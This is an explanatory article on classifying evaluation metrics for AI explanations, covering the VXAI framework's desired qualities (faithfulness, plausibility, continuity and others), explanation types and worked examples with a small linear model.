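# How evaluation metrics for AI explanations are classified: desired qualities, explanation types and levels of contextuality

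## What does it mean to evaluate an AI explanation?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what models do in terms people can understand. This is needed because many of the most capable models, especially deep neural networks, compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a model produced a particular output. Researchers have therefore developed methods that produce simpler explanations, such as a heatmap laid over a photograph or a sentence stating what would have had to differ for a loan application to succeed. Evaluating such an explanation means judging how good it is, which can include whether it is true to the model, short enough to read, and convincing. An explanation can have some of these qualities without the others.

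Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of AI explanation methods. More than half wanted explanations to debug a model or increase trust in it, but 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% either had not evaluated whether their explanations were true to the model or had assumed they were.

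### The thing explained, the method and the explanation

Suppose a neural network that sorts photographs by their content labels one of them "dog", and somebody wants to know why. The network, the photograph and the label together are the *explanandum*, the thing to be explained.

To explain it, they might run an *explanation method* such as Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced for image models. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which consists of many small grids of numbers. Each grid responds to some visual pattern at each place in the image. The method computes how much the "dog" score would change if each cell changed slightly (the gradient), then averages the gradients over each grid to get that grid's weight. It adds up the grids, each multiplied by its weight, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the coarse result (14 by 14 cells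 in some networks) over the photograph. The resulting heatmap is the *explanation*. It is a feature attribution, a common type of explanation that gives each input feature, here a patch of the image, a number for its importance to the output.

Papers differ in what they mean by "explanation" and "explanans". *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), whose classification of metrics is central to what follows, takes its vocabulary from *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021). There, "explanation" means the process and "explanans" its output, so Grad-CAM is the explanation and the heatmap is the explanans. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) instead uses "explanans" for the factors cited to account for the explanandum, such as the model's inputs or its training data. Below, "explanation" always means the output that a person sees.

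A more serious ambiguity is what the explanation is supposed to explain. A hospital might want to know why the model labelled a scan malignant or why the tumour is malignant, and the answers can differ. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* attributes much of the confusion in the field to work that doesn't specify which kind of question it addresses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make a corresponding distinction between two standards of correctness. An explanation can be judged against the features responsible for the label in the data or against the features that influence the model's prediction. Most evaluation frameworks use the second standard, under which a correct explanation shows any spurious cue the model relies on, such as a hospital's stamp in the corner of a scan.

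Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation accounts for one output, as the heatmap does for one photograph, while a *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that people need local explanations to justify a specific decision, such as a rejected loan application, and global ones for scientific understanding or to detect bias. The distinction matters less for metrics than for methods. Dembinsky and colleagues do not sort metrics by scope because most metrics can be adapted to either kind of explanation. For example, one can average the scores of many local explanations, or measure a change in accuracy over a whole dataset instead of a change in one output.

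### Why looking is not enough

The simplest way to evaluate a heatmap is to look at it. Doshi-Velez and Kim described the standard behind much early work as "you'll know it when you see it". Nauta and colleagues, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that 33% evaluated their methods only with anecdotal evidence, typically a few chosen examples, while 58% applied some quantitative test.

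A heatmap depends on both the model and the explanation method, and either can be at fault. Dembinsky and colleagues describe four cases. If both are sound, the heatmap looks sensible and the viewer is right to trust it. If only the model is flawed, the heatmap looks odd because it accurately reflects the model. If only the method is flawed, the heatmap looks odd even though the model is sound. If both are flawed, the errors may hide each other and make the heatmap look sensible. A viewer who judges by appearance therefore reaches the correct conclusion only when both the model and the method are sound.

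An accurate heatmap can expose a bad model. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a model to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, and it reached 82% accuracy on their test set. Grad-CAM's heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90%. The count of the training pictures and the retrained model showed that the odd heatmaps were right, but a viewer with only the heatmaps would have had neither.

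The opposite error is easier to miss. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that heatmaps from several popular methods looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any model. They also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training set, but on new images it does no better than guessing. One method, Guided Backpropagation, still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit as relevant, as one would hope to see if the network had learned to read digits. This experiment reproduced the case of two hidden faults. The edge detector comparison shows that the problem is somewhat worse than the four cases suggest, because a method that ignores the model can also draw a sensible picture for a sound model.

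Even when explanation methods agree on the obvious region, they may not reflect the model equally well. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied several methods to a classifier of breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they display, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion. The researchers then removed image patches from the model's computation, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.336 for Grad-CAM and about 0.445 for GMAR, a method built for the same type of network. Removing patches in random order gave 0.512. Heatmaps that a radiologist might find equally convincing therefore differed considerably in how well they identified what the model used. The classifier was only 57% accurate, but the comparison still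 holds because an explanation should reflect the model whether or not the model is any good.

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) add in *Why do explanations fail?* that an explanation can also fail because the reader misunderstands it, even when it is faithful and the prediction is accurate. They argue that developers should first check faithfulness (how accurately and completely the explanation reflects what drives the model's output), because this check is technical, needs no users, and later checks all depend on it. That seems right, but their claim that gradient-based methods with a closed formula are faithful by design is less convincing. Guided Backpropagation is such a method, and Adebayo and colleagues found that its heatmaps did not change even when they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones. A method can therefore compute its formula correctly without showing what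 drives the model's output.

### Evaluation with people and without

If looking is too loose, what should replace it? Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three approaches.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation in its real setting. For example, doctors diagnose patients with its help, and the experimenter measures whether their diagnoses improve. A useful baseline is how much explanations written by other people help them. *Human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task, which allows lay participants and larger samples. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, use an explanation to predict the model's output, or state what change to the input would alter that output. *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and instead computes a score, using a formal definition of quality as a proxy. Dembinsky and colleagues combine the two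 approaches that involve people into one, which they call human-grounded, and contrast it with what they call functionality-grounded evaluation. The metrics discussed from here on are functionally grounded.

Machine-learning researchers rarely evaluate explanations with people, though estimates of how rarely vary widely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, used keywords to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 also used terms for tests or feedback involving people. They read those 253 and counted 128 that had run a human study, or 0.7% of all the papers found. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 11% had user studies and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The 0.7% figure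 is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and would have missed user studies mentioned only in the body of a paper.

Cost is part of the reason for computing scores, but a better reason is that a person looking at a heatmap cannot observe the model's computation, and so cannot say whether the heatmap reflects it. People are the proper judges of whether an explanation is understandable or helps them in a task, but checking faithfulness requires testing the model.

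Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy, though they made allowances for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. Much later work has dropped the condition that the proxy be validated first. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers now optimise proxy scores without checking that they predict any benefit to users, so the metrics are mathematically precise but practically meaningless. They want each automated metric treated as a hypothesis about a particular task, to be confirmed with people. Faithfulness metrics may still measure faithfulness, but a high score, even a valid one, is no evidence that the explanation will help anybody.

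Three terms distinguish such claims. A *desideratum* is a quality that an explanation ought to have, such as faithfulness. A *metric* is a defined procedure that assigns a number, the *score*, to an explanation or explanation method. In the breast MRI study, the desideratum was faithfulness, the metric was the removal of patches in order of importance, and Grad-CAM's score was 0.336. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, call the mapping from qualities to metrics "neither unique nor exact". Two metrics for the same quality may rank the same methods differently, and a method can score well without having the quality. Their example is a heatmap that scores well only because removing the regions it highlights makes the image look so unnatural that the model's confidence collapses.

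### The VXAI framework

VXAI (for "eValuation of XAI") is an attempt to organize the hundreds of metrics that now exist. Dembinsky and colleagues, most of them at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, released it as a preprint in 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. It classifies metrics by which of seven desiderata (desired qualities) they address, which of five types of explanation they apply to, and which of five levels of *contextuality* they have. Contextuality is how far a metric depends on, or intervenes in, the model and the data. Each metric has a single level of contextuality but may address more than one desideratum and apply to several types of explanation.

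The classification rests on a literature review. Papers often introduce a metric in passing, alongside a new explanation method, so a keyword search would miss many metrics. The reviewers therefore searched three databases mainly for surveys, last searching on 15 January 2025, and followed reference lists back to the original proposals. They reviewed 1,459 papers, screened 866 in full and included 362. These papers proposed over 400 metrics, which the reviewers merged into 41 groups of similar construction. They included only papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one, so the number of references behind a group reflects how often researchers have devised versions of it and is weak evidence of how often anyone uses it. They did not search for later papers citing the ones they had found, so gaps are most likely among the newest metrics. They also did not run the metrics on actual models,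 so the grouping shows which metrics are similar in design but not whether their scores agree.

### A running example

A model small enough to work out by hand will serve to compare metrics. It takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes

f = 3a + 2b.

The model ignores the third feature, *c*. The explanandum is the model's output at (1, 1, 1), which is 5. Removing a feature means resetting it to its value in a *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of information. Here the baseline is (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0.

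Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the output for the full input minus the output with that feature removed. Removing *a* lowers the output from 5 to 2, so its importance is 3. Removing *b* lowers the output from 5 to 3, so its importance is 2. Removing *c* leaves the output at 5, so its importance is 0. These importances sum to the full output because the model only adds. If it multiplied *a* by *b* instead, removing either one would reduce the output to zero, so each would have an importance equal to the full output.

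Now suppose that three explanation methods return three different feature attributions for this output:

| Attribution | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A matches the importances just calculated. B assigns most of the importance to the feature that the model does not use. C correctly includes *a*, the most important feature, but attributes the entire output to it and leaves out *b*. Each row adds up to 5, the model's output, so checking the totals would not distinguish between them.

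## Which qualities should a good explanation have?

Attribution A is the best of the three in the running example if the only aim is to match the model. People also want explanations that are quick to read, make sense to them and do not change without reason. Researchers have been listing such qualities since the 1990s. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on which matter most, although many authors name faithfulness as a critical one. The choice of list affects how researchers interpret a score, because the same test can count as evidence of faithfulness under one list and of plausibility under another.

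### The main lists

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, trace the use of such qualities back to 1995, when researchers judged explanations of rule-based models by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Dembinsky and colleagues find the same four ideas in Andrews and colleagues (1995), the oldest list they compare. They also report that Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) separated the properties of a method, such as its running time and the models it works with, from those of a single explanation, such as comprehensibility and stability. Markus and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues (both 2021) share a shorter scheme with two main headings, interpretability and fidelity. Interpretability covers clarity, broadness (how generally the explanation applies) and parsimony, while fidelity covers soundness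 and completeness.

The longest of the well-known lists is the "Co-12", which Nauta and colleagues set out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Its twelve properties all begin with "Co":

- **Content:** correctness (truth to the model), completeness (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers), consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), contrastivity (the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others) and covariate complexity (how hard the features in the explanation are to understand).
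- **Presentation:** compactness (size), composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether the explanation includes probability information).
- **User:** context (relevance to the user's needs), coherence (agreement with what the user already believes) and controllability (whether the user can interact with or correct the explanation).

Researchers who adopt the Co-12 tend to use only part of it. Schiller and colleagues wanted to evaluate explanations that show which features make a model uncertain. They kept correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness, and dropped the other eight properties because these depend on the application, require users or raise conceptual problems. They also had to add their own property, "conveyance", which is whether the explanation reflects a deliberate increase in the model's uncertainty.

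*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) presents a software toolkit whose metrics fall into six categories. Faithfulness metrics check whether explanations follow the model's predictive behaviour, robustness metrics whether they stay stable when the input changes slightly, and complexity metrics whether they use few features. Localisation metrics check whether an explanation centres on a region of interest, such as a box around a dog in an image. Randomisation metrics check whether an explanation deteriorates when the model's parameters or the data labels are randomised, and axiomatic metrics check whether it satisfies certain formal properties.

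### The seven qualities in VXAI

Dembinsky and colleagues compared these and several other lists before settling on seven desired qualities. They divide explaining into two stages, in which a method produces information about the model and a person then makes sense of it. Five technical qualities concern the first stage, and two interpretability qualities concern the second. The right-hand column shows how many of the 41 metric groups fully serve each quality.

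| Quality (VXAI's name, if different) | Side | Requirement | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness (Parsimony) | Interpretability | The explanation is short and simple | 5 |
| Plausibility | Interpretability | The explanation matches human expectations | 12 |
| Coverage | Technical | Every input or output gets an explanation | 2 |
| Faithfulness (Fidelity) | Technical | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning | 18 |
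| Continuity | Technical | Similar inputs or models get similar explanations | 6 |
| Consistency | Technical | Repeated runs give the same explanation | 2 |
| Efficiency | Technical | The method is fast and works with many models | 1 |

The column adds up to more than 41 because some groups fully serve two qualities. Three more groups contribute partly to faithfulness, and one contributes partly to consistency.

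These numbers don't reliably show how important each quality is. Efficiency needs few metrics because running time can be measured with a clock, whereas faithfulness has 18 groups of metrics partly because there is no accepted way to measure it. Efficiency also includes portability, the range of models a method can handle, for which Dembinsky and colleagues found no metric.

The next table shows roughly how the lists correspond. It follows the comparisons in their paper and on the framework's website, DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*.

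| VXAI quality | Andrews and colleagues | Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec | Markus and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues | Co-12 | Quantus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | comprehensibility | comprehensibility | parsimony | compactness, covariate complexity | complexity |
| Plausibility | – | – | clarity | coherence, contrastivity | localisation |
| Coverage | – | representativeness | broadness | – | – |
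| Faithfulness | fidelity | fidelity | soundness, completeness | correctness, completeness | faithfulness |
| Continuity | – | stability | – | continuity | robustness |
| Consistency | consistency | stability (in part) | – | consistency | – |
| Efficiency | – | algorithmic complexity, portability, translucency | – | – | – |
| Not a quality in VXAI | accuracy | accuracy, certainty, novelty, expressive power, consistency between models | – | composition, confidence, context, controllability | axiomatic, randomisation |

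Only faithfulness and conciseness appear in every list. Some of the qualities matched across lists are only roughly equivalent. For example, representativeness is the number of cases that one explanation covers, whereas VXAI's coverage is the share of cases for which the method produces any explanation.

### Correctness and completeness

Nauta and colleagues use the courtroom oath to distinguish correctness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). They divide completeness into two kinds. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, so a printout of every parameter would be fully reasoning-complete. Output-completeness is how far the explanation accounts for the model's output.

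Dembinsky and colleagues merge correctness and completeness into one quality, faithfulness. They argue that a heatmap misrepresents the model whether it omits a relevant region or adds an irrelevant one, and that the two faults are hard to measure separately.

The first argument is true, but it is a weak reason to merge them, because an auditor would want to know which kind of error to expect. In the running example, attribution C leaves out *b*, while attribution B adds the irrelevant *c*. If the model decided on loans and *b* were the applicant's sex, C would hide that the model uses it. If *c* were the applicant's sex instead, B would wrongly indicate that the model uses it.

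Nauta and colleagues link twelve evaluation methods to correctness, completeness or both, but only four to both. The preservation check, which they link to completeness alone, gives the model only the features that the explanation marks and tests whether the result stays the same. Keeping only *a*, as C suggests, changes the result from 5 to 3, while keeping all three features, as B suggests, leaves it at 5. The check therefore catches C's omission but misses B's irrelevant addition. The popular tests that remove features in order of importance are among the four methods linked to both qualities, which supports the case for merging the two. Still, a faithfulness score means little to readers who don't know which of the two faults the metric can detect.

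### Should different models get the same explanation?

Every list that includes consistency requires a method to give the same explanation when rerun on the same input and model. Some also require similar explanations for different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues attribute this requirement to Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, but reject it because of the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. Under this effect, there are often several valid accounts of the same event, and different models may reach the same prediction by different reasoning.

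The running example supports them. Suppose *b* and *c* were equal in every training example. A second model, g = 3a + 2c, would then fit the data as well as f, and both would output 5 at (1, 1, 1). A faithful attribution would be (3, 2, 0) for f and (3, 0, 2) for g. A metric that required the same explanation for both models would penalise a method that explained each one faithfully.

Nauta and colleagues set a narrower requirement, *implementation invariance*, which says that two models that give the same output for *every* input should get the same explanation. The models f and g give different outputs at (1, 1, 0), where f gives 5 and g gives 3, so the example doesn't count against this requirement. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Anders and colleagues (2020) as showing that models with the same outward behaviour can work very differently inside, which is a better objection.

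Two models that give the same output for every input should have the same explanation if it describes how the output depends on the input, because that dependence is identical. If the explanations describe the computation inside each model, they may differ. Nauta and colleagues apply the requirement for identical explanations first to methods that observe only inputs and outputs, though they report the view that it is desirable for other methods too.

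The dispute affects practice less than one might expect. Schiller and colleagues include implementation invariance in their definition of consistency, but their metric only repeats the calculation on the same input with different random seeds, so it measures the narrower quality that Dembinsky and colleagues define.

### Is plausibility a merit?

The case for plausibility is that people accept and interpret an explanation more easily when it fits what they already know. Nauta and colleagues report Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) argument that plausibility must be evaluated separately from faithfulness, because an explanation that seems reasonable to a user may not reflect the model's reasoning. Sokol and Vogt add that an explanation can persuade users that they understand a system when they do not.

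Plausibility may not be a desirable quality at all. The heatmaps that exposed the biased classifier of doctors and nurses were useful because they looked wrong, and a plausibility metric would have given them a low score.

Of two equally faithful explanations, the more plausible one is easier to work with because it uses familiar ideas. Without evidence of faithfulness, however, a high plausibility score is little reason to favour a method. Researchers have often relied on plausibility anyway. Among the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 73 introduced an explanation method and measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence, the review's term for plausibility.

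Some measures of coherence do not involve human expectations. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, assesses coherence by how much different explanation methods agree, an approach that Nauta and colleagues also list. This agreement might reflect what the model does or a flaw the methods share.

### Qualities and techniques

Dembinsky and colleagues object that the categories in Quantus mix two principles. Faithfulness, robustness and complexity are qualities someone might want in an explanation, whereas localisation, randomisation and axiomatic are names for groups of metrics that work in similar ways. Hedström and colleagues might not disagree, since they wrote that they had grouped the metrics by "logical similarity" to organise the source code. But later papers use the categories as though they were qualities. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) calls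 the same six "categories of explanation quality", and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) lists localisation alongside faithfulness and robustness among the "key desiderata".

The Quantus toolkit's page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, lists completeness as an axiomatic metric. It checks whether the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. Another axiomatic metric, input invariance, shifts the input in a way that does not affect the model and checks that the attributions stay the same. Both metrics test a formal rule, but completeness is about the attributions' total and input invariance is about their stability.

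Randomisation is also a technique for testing explanations, not a quality they should have. An evaluator scrambles the model's parameters and checks whether the heatmap changes. If it stays much the same, the explanation method may be unfaithful to the model, as the test showed for Guided Backpropagation. VXAI classifies the test under faithfulness.

Metrics can also be hard to sort by quality. One of the randomisation metrics in Quantus compares the explanation for the original class with the explanation for another class chosen at random. In the Co-12 this would be a test of contrastivity, which Dembinsky and colleagues place under plausibility because people expect explanations of different things to differ. This placement is odd because, if a model computes its "dog" and "cat" scores from different features, an identical heatmap for both is unfaithful regardless of what people expect.

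The same name can also refer to different qualities. The completeness metric just described is narrower than either kind of completeness in the Co-12. Quantus also has a robustness metric called "consistency", which measures how likely inputs with the same explanation are to have the same predicted label. This differs from consistency in any of the lists above. The toolkit's developers warn that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims, which is a good reason to record the technique and the quality separately.

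### What VXAI leaves out

Dembinsky and colleagues include a quality only if it meets two conditions. It must be a property of the explanation or the method that produces it, not of the model, and it must be possible to at least approximate it computationally, without asking people. Several qualities on the older lists fail one of these conditions.

The framework excludes accuracy, which is how well an explanation such as a set of rules predicts the true answers, because it judges explanations against the model's answers. It excludes confidence because a probability attached to an explanation is extra information that would itself need evaluating as an explanation. It also excludes controllability, because this is a property of how software presents the explanation and the only measure found for it requires user interaction.

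Dembinsky and colleagues' reasons for omitting context are less convincing. They say that relevance to a particular user is too subjective to measure by proxy, except for the part that plausibility already covers. Yet Nauta and colleagues list a proxy for it, which is how hard it would be for the user to act on a counterfactual (an explanation that states what would have to change to alter the output). VXAI also has a group of "actionability" metrics, which Dembinsky and colleagues assign to plausibility and faithfulness.

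These exclusions follow from the decision to study only metrics that do not require human participants. They are not evidence that users care less about controllability than about, for example, continuity.

### Conflicts between qualities

Dembinsky and colleagues use two trivial explanations to show why no quality is enough on its own. A heatmap that highlights the entire image is complete because it leaves out nothing the model used, but it is not concise and almost certainly marks regions that did not affect the model's output. An explanation that names the same concept for every input is consistent, continuous and concise, but it is unlikely to be correct or complete because it ignores the input.

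Some of the qualities desired in an explanation conflict, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) concludes from earlier work that no single explanation will have them all. For example, if a model is too complex to understand, any explanation simple enough to read must leave something out, so faithfulness conflicts with conciseness. This conflict depends partly on the model, and some researchers reduce it by training models that simple explanations can describe faithfully.

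Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, put such conflicts into mathematical form. They define a loss for each quality, where zero is perfect. Let *w* be the attribution for an input. One of their definitions of faithfulness compares *w* with the gradient ∇f, which states how fast the output changes with each feature:

faithfulness loss = Σ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖²

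Their basic robustness loss, which corresponds to continuity in VXAI, compares the attributions for pairs of inputs, weighted by how similar the inputs are (s):

robustness loss = Σ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² · s(xₙ, xₘ)

Faithfulness and robustness can conflict even in a model with one feature, f = x². Its gradient is 2 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 3. Attributions of 2 and 6 are perfectly faithful, but their robustness loss is (6 − 2)² = 16, counting the pair once with a weight of 1. Giving both inputs an attribution of 4 reduces the robustness loss to zero but raises the faithfulness loss to 2² + 2² = 8. If the two losses count equally, attributions of about 3.33 and 4.67 give the lowest total, with a faithfulness loss of 3.56 and a robustness loss of 1.78. No attributions make both losses zero, because the gradient differs between the two inputs.

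Tadesse and colleagues consider two further qualities, complexity and smoothness. Complexity is the sum of the absolute attributions, and an explanation is smooth if similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, get similar attributions. They state that no explanation can be best on all four qualities unless the model is linear, meaning its gradient is the same everywhere.

Under these definitions, even a linear model does not guarantee an explanation with every quality. In the running example, which is linear, the attribution (3, 2, 0) has zero faithfulness loss and zero robustness loss at every input. But its complexity is 5, and it is not smooth if the three features count as similar. Like the concept that never changes, the empty attribution (0, 0, 0) does well on every quality except the one that involves the model. It is perfect on complexity, smoothness and robustness, but its faithfulness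 loss is 3² + 2² = 13.

Their solution is a method called POE (Property Optimized Explanations). The user chooses a weight for each loss, and the method finds the attribution with the lowest weighted total. They compared POE on simple mathematical functions with established methods, including SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many points scattered around the input. Scattering the points more widely is supposed to make explanations more robust, but for a cubic function it made them less faithful without making them more robust, and for an exponential function it could make them both less faithful and less robust. POE was able to produce the full range of compromises between faithfulness and robustness.

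POE had an advantage in this comparison because it directly minimises the losses that served as the scores. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that once a method optimises a metric, that metric may no longer be a reliable check on it. The experiments still show that users can choose the balance deliberately, but without human participants they cannot show which balance is useful.

### Ranking and dependence

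Dembinsky and colleagues tentatively rank the seven qualities. Faithfulness comes first because without it an explanation could be completely arbitrary. Consistency and continuity follow, since explanations that vary for reasons unrelated to the model are hard to trust. Conciseness and plausibility come next because they help people understand an explanation but don't show that it is reliable. Coverage and efficiency come last, as a bonus. The researchers add that no exact order could suit every setting and that a quality may be irrelevant for some uses.

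Studies with users support that caution. Tadesse and colleagues cite research in which people audited a model better with faithful explanations, but predicted its behaviour in new cases better with robust ones. An explanation that captures the general trend may help more with prediction than one that records every local variation. The evidence on detecting bias is less clear. They cite one study that favours smooth explanations over faithful ones, and another showing that a more faithful, less compact explanation is essential.

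Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026) argue in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* that most lists of desiderata present their items as equals, which hides the fact that some presuppose others. Trust and accountability, for example, rely on faithfulness and robustness. They propose drawing the desiderata as a graph, with an arrow from each prerequisite to whatever depends on it. They draw one graph for people overseeing an AI system and another for a legal audit. Their set of desiderata is much broader than VXAI's because it includes qualities of the model, its users and the institutions around it.

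The graphs are less well supported than the general argument. In the oversight case, Zhang and colleagues treat the AI system's robustness as dependent on the robustness of its explanations, although a model can be robust without being explained. They acknowledge that the graphs are based on their own judgement and that other experts might draw them differently.

Their objection applies only partly to VXAI, which does rank faithfulness first among its seven qualities. If faithfulness were merely the most important quality, a large gain in plausibility could make up for a small loss of faithfulness, and a weighted average of the scores would be a reasonable summary. But Dembinsky and colleagues rank it first because an unfaithful explanation may offer no real insight into the model. This reason implies that plausibility counts only once an explanation reaches some minimum of faithfulness,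 and an average would hide a failure to reach it.

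## What types of explanation are there, and which metrics fit each?

A metric has to suit the type of explanation as well as the quality being measured. Counting the features that a counterfactual changes is easy, but a heatmap doesn't change any features, and a written explanation contains no scores to compare with the model's behaviour. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore sort metrics by both explanation type and quality.

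### The five types

A *feature attribution*, such as Grad-CAM's heatmap, is a set of importance scores for the input features. For a rejected loan application, the scores might be −0.6 for income and +0.1 for age. Some methods only mark each feature as important or unimportant.

A *concept explanation* also consists of importance scores, but for higher-level ideas, which researchers usually extract from the model's intermediate layers. For example, it might show that "stripes" contributed strongly to the label "zebra". Unlike a pixel, a concept such as stripes can keep the same meaning across many images.

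An *example explanation* consists of one or more inputs. The best-known kind is the counterfactual. For a rejected loan applicant, this could be the same applicant with €5,000 more income, whom the model would accept. Other kinds are prototypes, such as a typical rejected applicant, and influential training points, which are the past cases that most affected what the model learned.

A *white-box surrogate* is a model that imitates the original but is simple enough for people to read. A bank might summarise its neural network with the rule "reject if income is below €30,000 and there are more than two existing debts". A surrogate can imitate the original for all inputs or only for those similar to a given input.

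A *natural-language explanation* is text generated to justify an output, such as "The applicant's income is too low for the repayments". The model can write it along with its prediction, or a separate language model can write it afterwards. Dembinsky and colleagues exclude sentences that only restate an attribution using a template, because an evaluator can score the attribution itself.

Concept explanations can combine local and global information, which is another reason not to sort metrics into local and global ones. For example, detecting stripes in one photograph is local, but the average contribution of stripes to the label "zebra" is global. The framework also doesn't separate explanations built into the model from those added after training, or separate tables, images and graphs, because most metrics work in all these cases.

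### Overlap between the types

Some methods belong to two types. LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one input and presents the linear model's weights as attributions. In the running example, f = 3a + 2b is already linear, so an ideal fit would reproduce it and return the attribution (3, 2, 0). An evaluator could check how well the fitted model predicts f's outputs, as for any surrogate, or test the three numbers as an attribution.

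Methods of different types can also produce similar-looking output. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey of 148 people that compared a concept method, a prototype method and an attribution method on photographs of animals. All three produced heatmaps, but their different graphical styles confused the pilot participants, so the organiser had to redraw them in one format. The prototype method received the most votes, a result that concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness.

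DFKI presents the overlap as an advantage because it lets researchers reuse metrics across types. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) uses counterfactuals to evaluate explanations that pick out important features. It looks for a counterfactual that changes only the chosen features, then scores the explanation method by whether the output switches and how much the input had to change. In the running example, a method that picked *c* would fail because no change to *c* affects f.

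In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) tested counterfactuals as though they were a surrogate model. They built a simple classifier that gives any new input the label of the nearest counterfactual example. It imitated the original model near the input being explained about as accurately as LIME did, even though LIME fits its linear model for that purpose.

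### How many metrics there are for each type

The table shows how many of VXAI's 41 groups of metrics apply to each type.

| Type | Published use | Published or adaptable | This type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Example explanations | 15 | 25 | 9 |
| White-box surrogates | 11 | 21 | 6 |
| Concept explanations | 6 | 22 | 1 |
| Natural-language explanations | 2 | 17 | 0 |

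The third column is larger because Dembinsky and colleagues marked a metric as adaptable to an explanation type when they found no published use of it for that type but thought it could plausibly work. They say nobody has validated these adaptations.

Many of the adaptations require measuring how similar two explanations are. An evaluator can calculate a correlation between two attributions. For two sentences, one option Dembinsky and colleagues list is BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts shared sequences of words. "The income was too low" and "This applicant earns too little" have almost the same meaning but share only the word "too". A consistency test that used BLEU would therefore show a large change where there was hardly any. The 17 metrics for language are better read as proposals than as working tools.

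Of the nine metrics that apply only to example explanations, eight were designed mainly for counterfactuals, and the ninth retrains the model to test influential training points. None is specific to prototypes, and most of the counterfactual metrics don't suit them, because a prototype is not an altered version of the input.

### Metrics for surrogates

A surrogate should behave like the model it stands in for, even when the model is wrong. The usual metric is the share of inputs for which the two give the same output or, for numerical outputs, the average difference between them.

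Suppose a bank approves applicants when f is at least 4, and the surrogate is the rule "approve if *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at least 0.5". Both approve (1, 1, 1), where f is 5, and both reject (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where f is 3 and 2. They disagree on (2, 0, 1), where f is 6, so the bank approves but the rule rejects. They therefore agree on three of the four applicants, or 75%.

High agreement can be misleading when one output is rare. If a model rejected 95% of applicants, the rule "reject everyone" would agree with it 95% of the time without explaining any of its decisions. Some researchers therefore calculate agreement separately for each output. Here, agreement would be 100% for rejections and 0% for approvals.

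Even perfect agreement on the available data does not show that the surrogate works the same way as the model. The earlier model g = 3a + 2c, for example, matches f whenever *b* and *c* are equal but uses a feature that f ignores. To detect this, evaluators can apply the same attribution method to both models and compare the most important features. These are *a* and *b* for f but *a* and *c* for g, so only one matches. Evaluators can also compare the two models' counterfactuals. Both tests depend on the explanation method used. An attribution method that barely responds to the model would give f and g similar attributions and hide the difference.

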